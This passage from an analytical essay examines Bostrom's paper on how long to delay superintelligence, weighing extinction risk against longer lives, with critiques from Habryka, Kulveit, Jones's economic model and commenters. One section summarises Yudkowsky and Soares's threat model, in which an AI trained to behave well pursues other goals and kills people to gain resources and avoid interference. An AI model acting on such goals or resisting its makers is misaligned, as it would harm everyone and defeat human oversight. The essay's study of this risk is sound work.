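If developers could have the system today, the best plan in the same scenario would be to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. So the "swift" half of the advice means accepting a higher chance of killing everyone to save people who would otherwise die in those five years. It also assumes that safety research would go as well after a rush. That seems doubtful, because some of the tools for testing the final system would presumably come from the years of work the developers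 skipped.

Bostrom also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. In the five-year scenario, when developers don't know the initial risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Testing only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

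Bostrom worries that a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later ones, push the work towards military projects or careless countries, or become a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its head start for extra safety work, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. One commenter replied that most of these dangers belong to pauses that fail, and are not objections to one that works. That is fair, but anyone who calls for a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail. Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy.

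### Wealth and long life in Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI makes people richer but carries a constant annual risk of extinction, and society must decide how long to keep using it.

Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in that year. If this ratio, called welfare, rises with the logarithm of income, each year of AI adds 0.1 to it. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as that gain exceeds 1% of welfare, so people should stop when welfare reaches 10, after 40 years. They would then be 55 times richer, but the risk of extinction over those 40 years would be one in three.

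The answer is very different if extra income loses its value faster than this. Under a common alternative assumption, that welfare can never rise above 7 however rich people become, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of only about 4%.

The prospect of a longer life could justify a larger risk of extinction than the prospect of wealth, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra wealth does. In a single gamble without discounting, if a life's welfare is now 6 units and wealth can't raise it above 7, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%. If success also doubles how long people live, the total welfare of a life rises to 14 units and the acceptable risk to 1 − 6/14, or 57%. Bostrom cites Jones's work for the result that the total risk worth taking is much greater if AI can reduce mortality.

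### Counting future generations

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. Every year of delay in settling space wastes energy that could support enormous numbers of people, but extinction would destroy a future that could last for billions of years. If the future would last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of it, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than that. He calculated that cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

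The two papers start from different moral views, so they don't contradict each other. The 2003 paper had already noted that speed would matter more on a person-affecting view, since people now alive might not survive a long delay.

Many of the paper's critics thought Bostrom was wrong to choose a person-affecting view. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, compared it to analysing what someone should do if they want to live and don't mind killing others. He also argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. Suppose people in 1300 had 25 years left on average, and someone offered them a 5% chance of 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction. The gamble would have raised their average remaining life to 70 years. If they had taken it, we probably wouldn't exist, and a person-affecting view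 doesn't count that as a loss.

Other commenters defended the view. One pointed out that many altruistic people hold it sincerely, because they think it matters more to help people who exist than to create happy new ones. Bostrom answered that the view could be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives several theories a share of the votes. He added that governments act more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might live over future eons. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but thought that this was very different from not minding extinction.

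The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the paper misrepresents even people now alive, since they want their children to be happy and the world to go on. Bostrom replied that love for children favours waiting while love for parents favours speed, and the paper suggests that the two may roughly cancel out. This addresses concern for living relatives but not the wish for humanity to continue, since no matching wish favours speed.

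Even a modest concern for later generations could justify a much longer wait. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model and calculated the effect of giving up a tenth of one's life expectancy for their sake. With a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the selfish choice is to launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People who accepted 1,008 years instead could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6%. The same commenter found an error in Bostrom's table. With a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31.4 years, not the 14.3 printed there.

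### The view that everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the default outcome of building an AI far more capable than people is that everyone dies. Companies adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into its code, and it could behave well for many reasons. Once it is far more capable than people, it will therefore probably pursue something other than what its makers wanted. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials and with nobody able to interfere, so such a system would have reason to kill people even if it bore them no ill will, and its developers would not survive to learn from the mistake.

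Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs, and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically engineered people of exceptional intelligence would work on making it safe.

In Bostrom's model, a 99% risk does not justify a very long delay by itself, because the best time to launch superintelligence also depends on how fast the risk falls. People should launch after five years if the risk halves every year, after 16 years if it falls by 10% a year, after 35 years if it falls by 1% a year, and never if it doesn't fall. So for people who count only the living, the case for a very long delay depends as much on slow progress in safety research as on the size of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think that progress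 is slow, which is one reason they would rather make people smarter first. They also care about the future that extinction would prevent.

Bostrom also replies that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. He suggests that the acceptable chance of misaligned superintelligence could therefore be higher than his figures for extinction, perhaps even 100%. That does not follow from survival alone, because his calculation depends on people gaining many extra years. An AI that spared them but did not cure their diseases would leave them with the 40 years they already had. Those who share Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of AI have little reason to expect a misaligned system to extend people's lives.

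### Consent and unequal benefit

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence would risk everyone's. Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's own wishes, as if a planner could decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that one can analyse a choice without saying who should make it, and that the real decision will probably come from processes that are "not morally optimal or maximally legitimate". He is right that the analysis could inform a vote as well as a company's decision. But if legitimacy matters, launching without asking people could be wrong even if most of them would have accepted the risk.

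Many people might refuse to take the risk. Most American adults in the Pew survey described earlier did not want treatments that would let them live to 120. For someone who sees no value in living longer than normal and expects life to be no better after the launch, no risk is acceptable.

The benefits may also be unequal. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country that leads in AI might gain more than others, but leaves this out of his calculations. Suppose that only some people get the treatment, and the rest live the 40 more years they would have had anyway. If half get it, the highest acceptable risk for the average person is still 94%. If one person in a hundred gets it, the figure falls to 25%. If 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else did, the world's average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. But these averages are misleading, because the people who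 miss out share the risk of death and gain nothing.

Another commenter raised an outcome worse than death, in which a few powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude. Someone replied that rulers with superhuman machines would have no economic use for servants, but the commenter thought the powerful also enjoy dominating others. Bostrom's model leaves out this outcome because it treats every failure as death. If a 1,400-year life in servitude could be as bad as a life of that length after success would be good, each percentage point of the risk of servitude would cancel a percentage point of the chance of success.

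A related objection starts from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom says that x can also stand for the share of people who die. In the simple calculation, killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years is then about as good as never launching. Most people would call that monstrous, though it is arguably better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that it would be "highly misleading" to say that his simple model shows a risk of up to 97% to be acceptable, because it shows only what happens to life expectancy. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same.

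### Whether people need superintelligence to live longer

The paper assumes that the death rate falls as soon as a launch succeeds. If treatments took another 20 years to develop and test, many people would die before getting them. That delay would lower the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 95% for someone who values every year equally, but from 44% to 21% for someone who discounts future years at 3% a year.

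Bostrom accepts that medicine might also succeed without superintelligence, which would remove much of the reason to hurry. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time, when the risk would be minimal. He also calculates that if the death rate fell to its youthful level when the system arrived in the five-year scenario above, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

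But Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. A commenter found this a strange omission from a paper that models safety progress in so much detail, and Bostrom's reply added some remarks but no numbers. The omission matters because his main tables assume that, without superintelligence, people will go on dying at today's rate. The slow progress described in earlier sections makes that assumption reasonable for the next decade or two, but it is much weaker for people in their twenties and thirties, who could wait longest.

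Another commenter saw a better gamble in cryonics, since failed preservation does not kill anyone else. If every person who died had a 50% chance of later revival, waiting would lead to half as many expected permanent deaths. Under the simplified rule, people would then wait about 14 years instead of nine, until the risk fell to 11%. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He thought there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that current preservation methods already work, which is more hopeful than the evidence from brain tissue justifies. He considered the main obstacle social, because hardly anyone signs up.

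He was less hopeful about longevity medicine, where progress has been slow, but suggested that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, when the available AI would be most useful. It is also a reason to make the pause longer once it starts, because researchers could use the AI they already had to develop treatments for ageing, and every treatment that worked would reduce the number of people who died during the pause.
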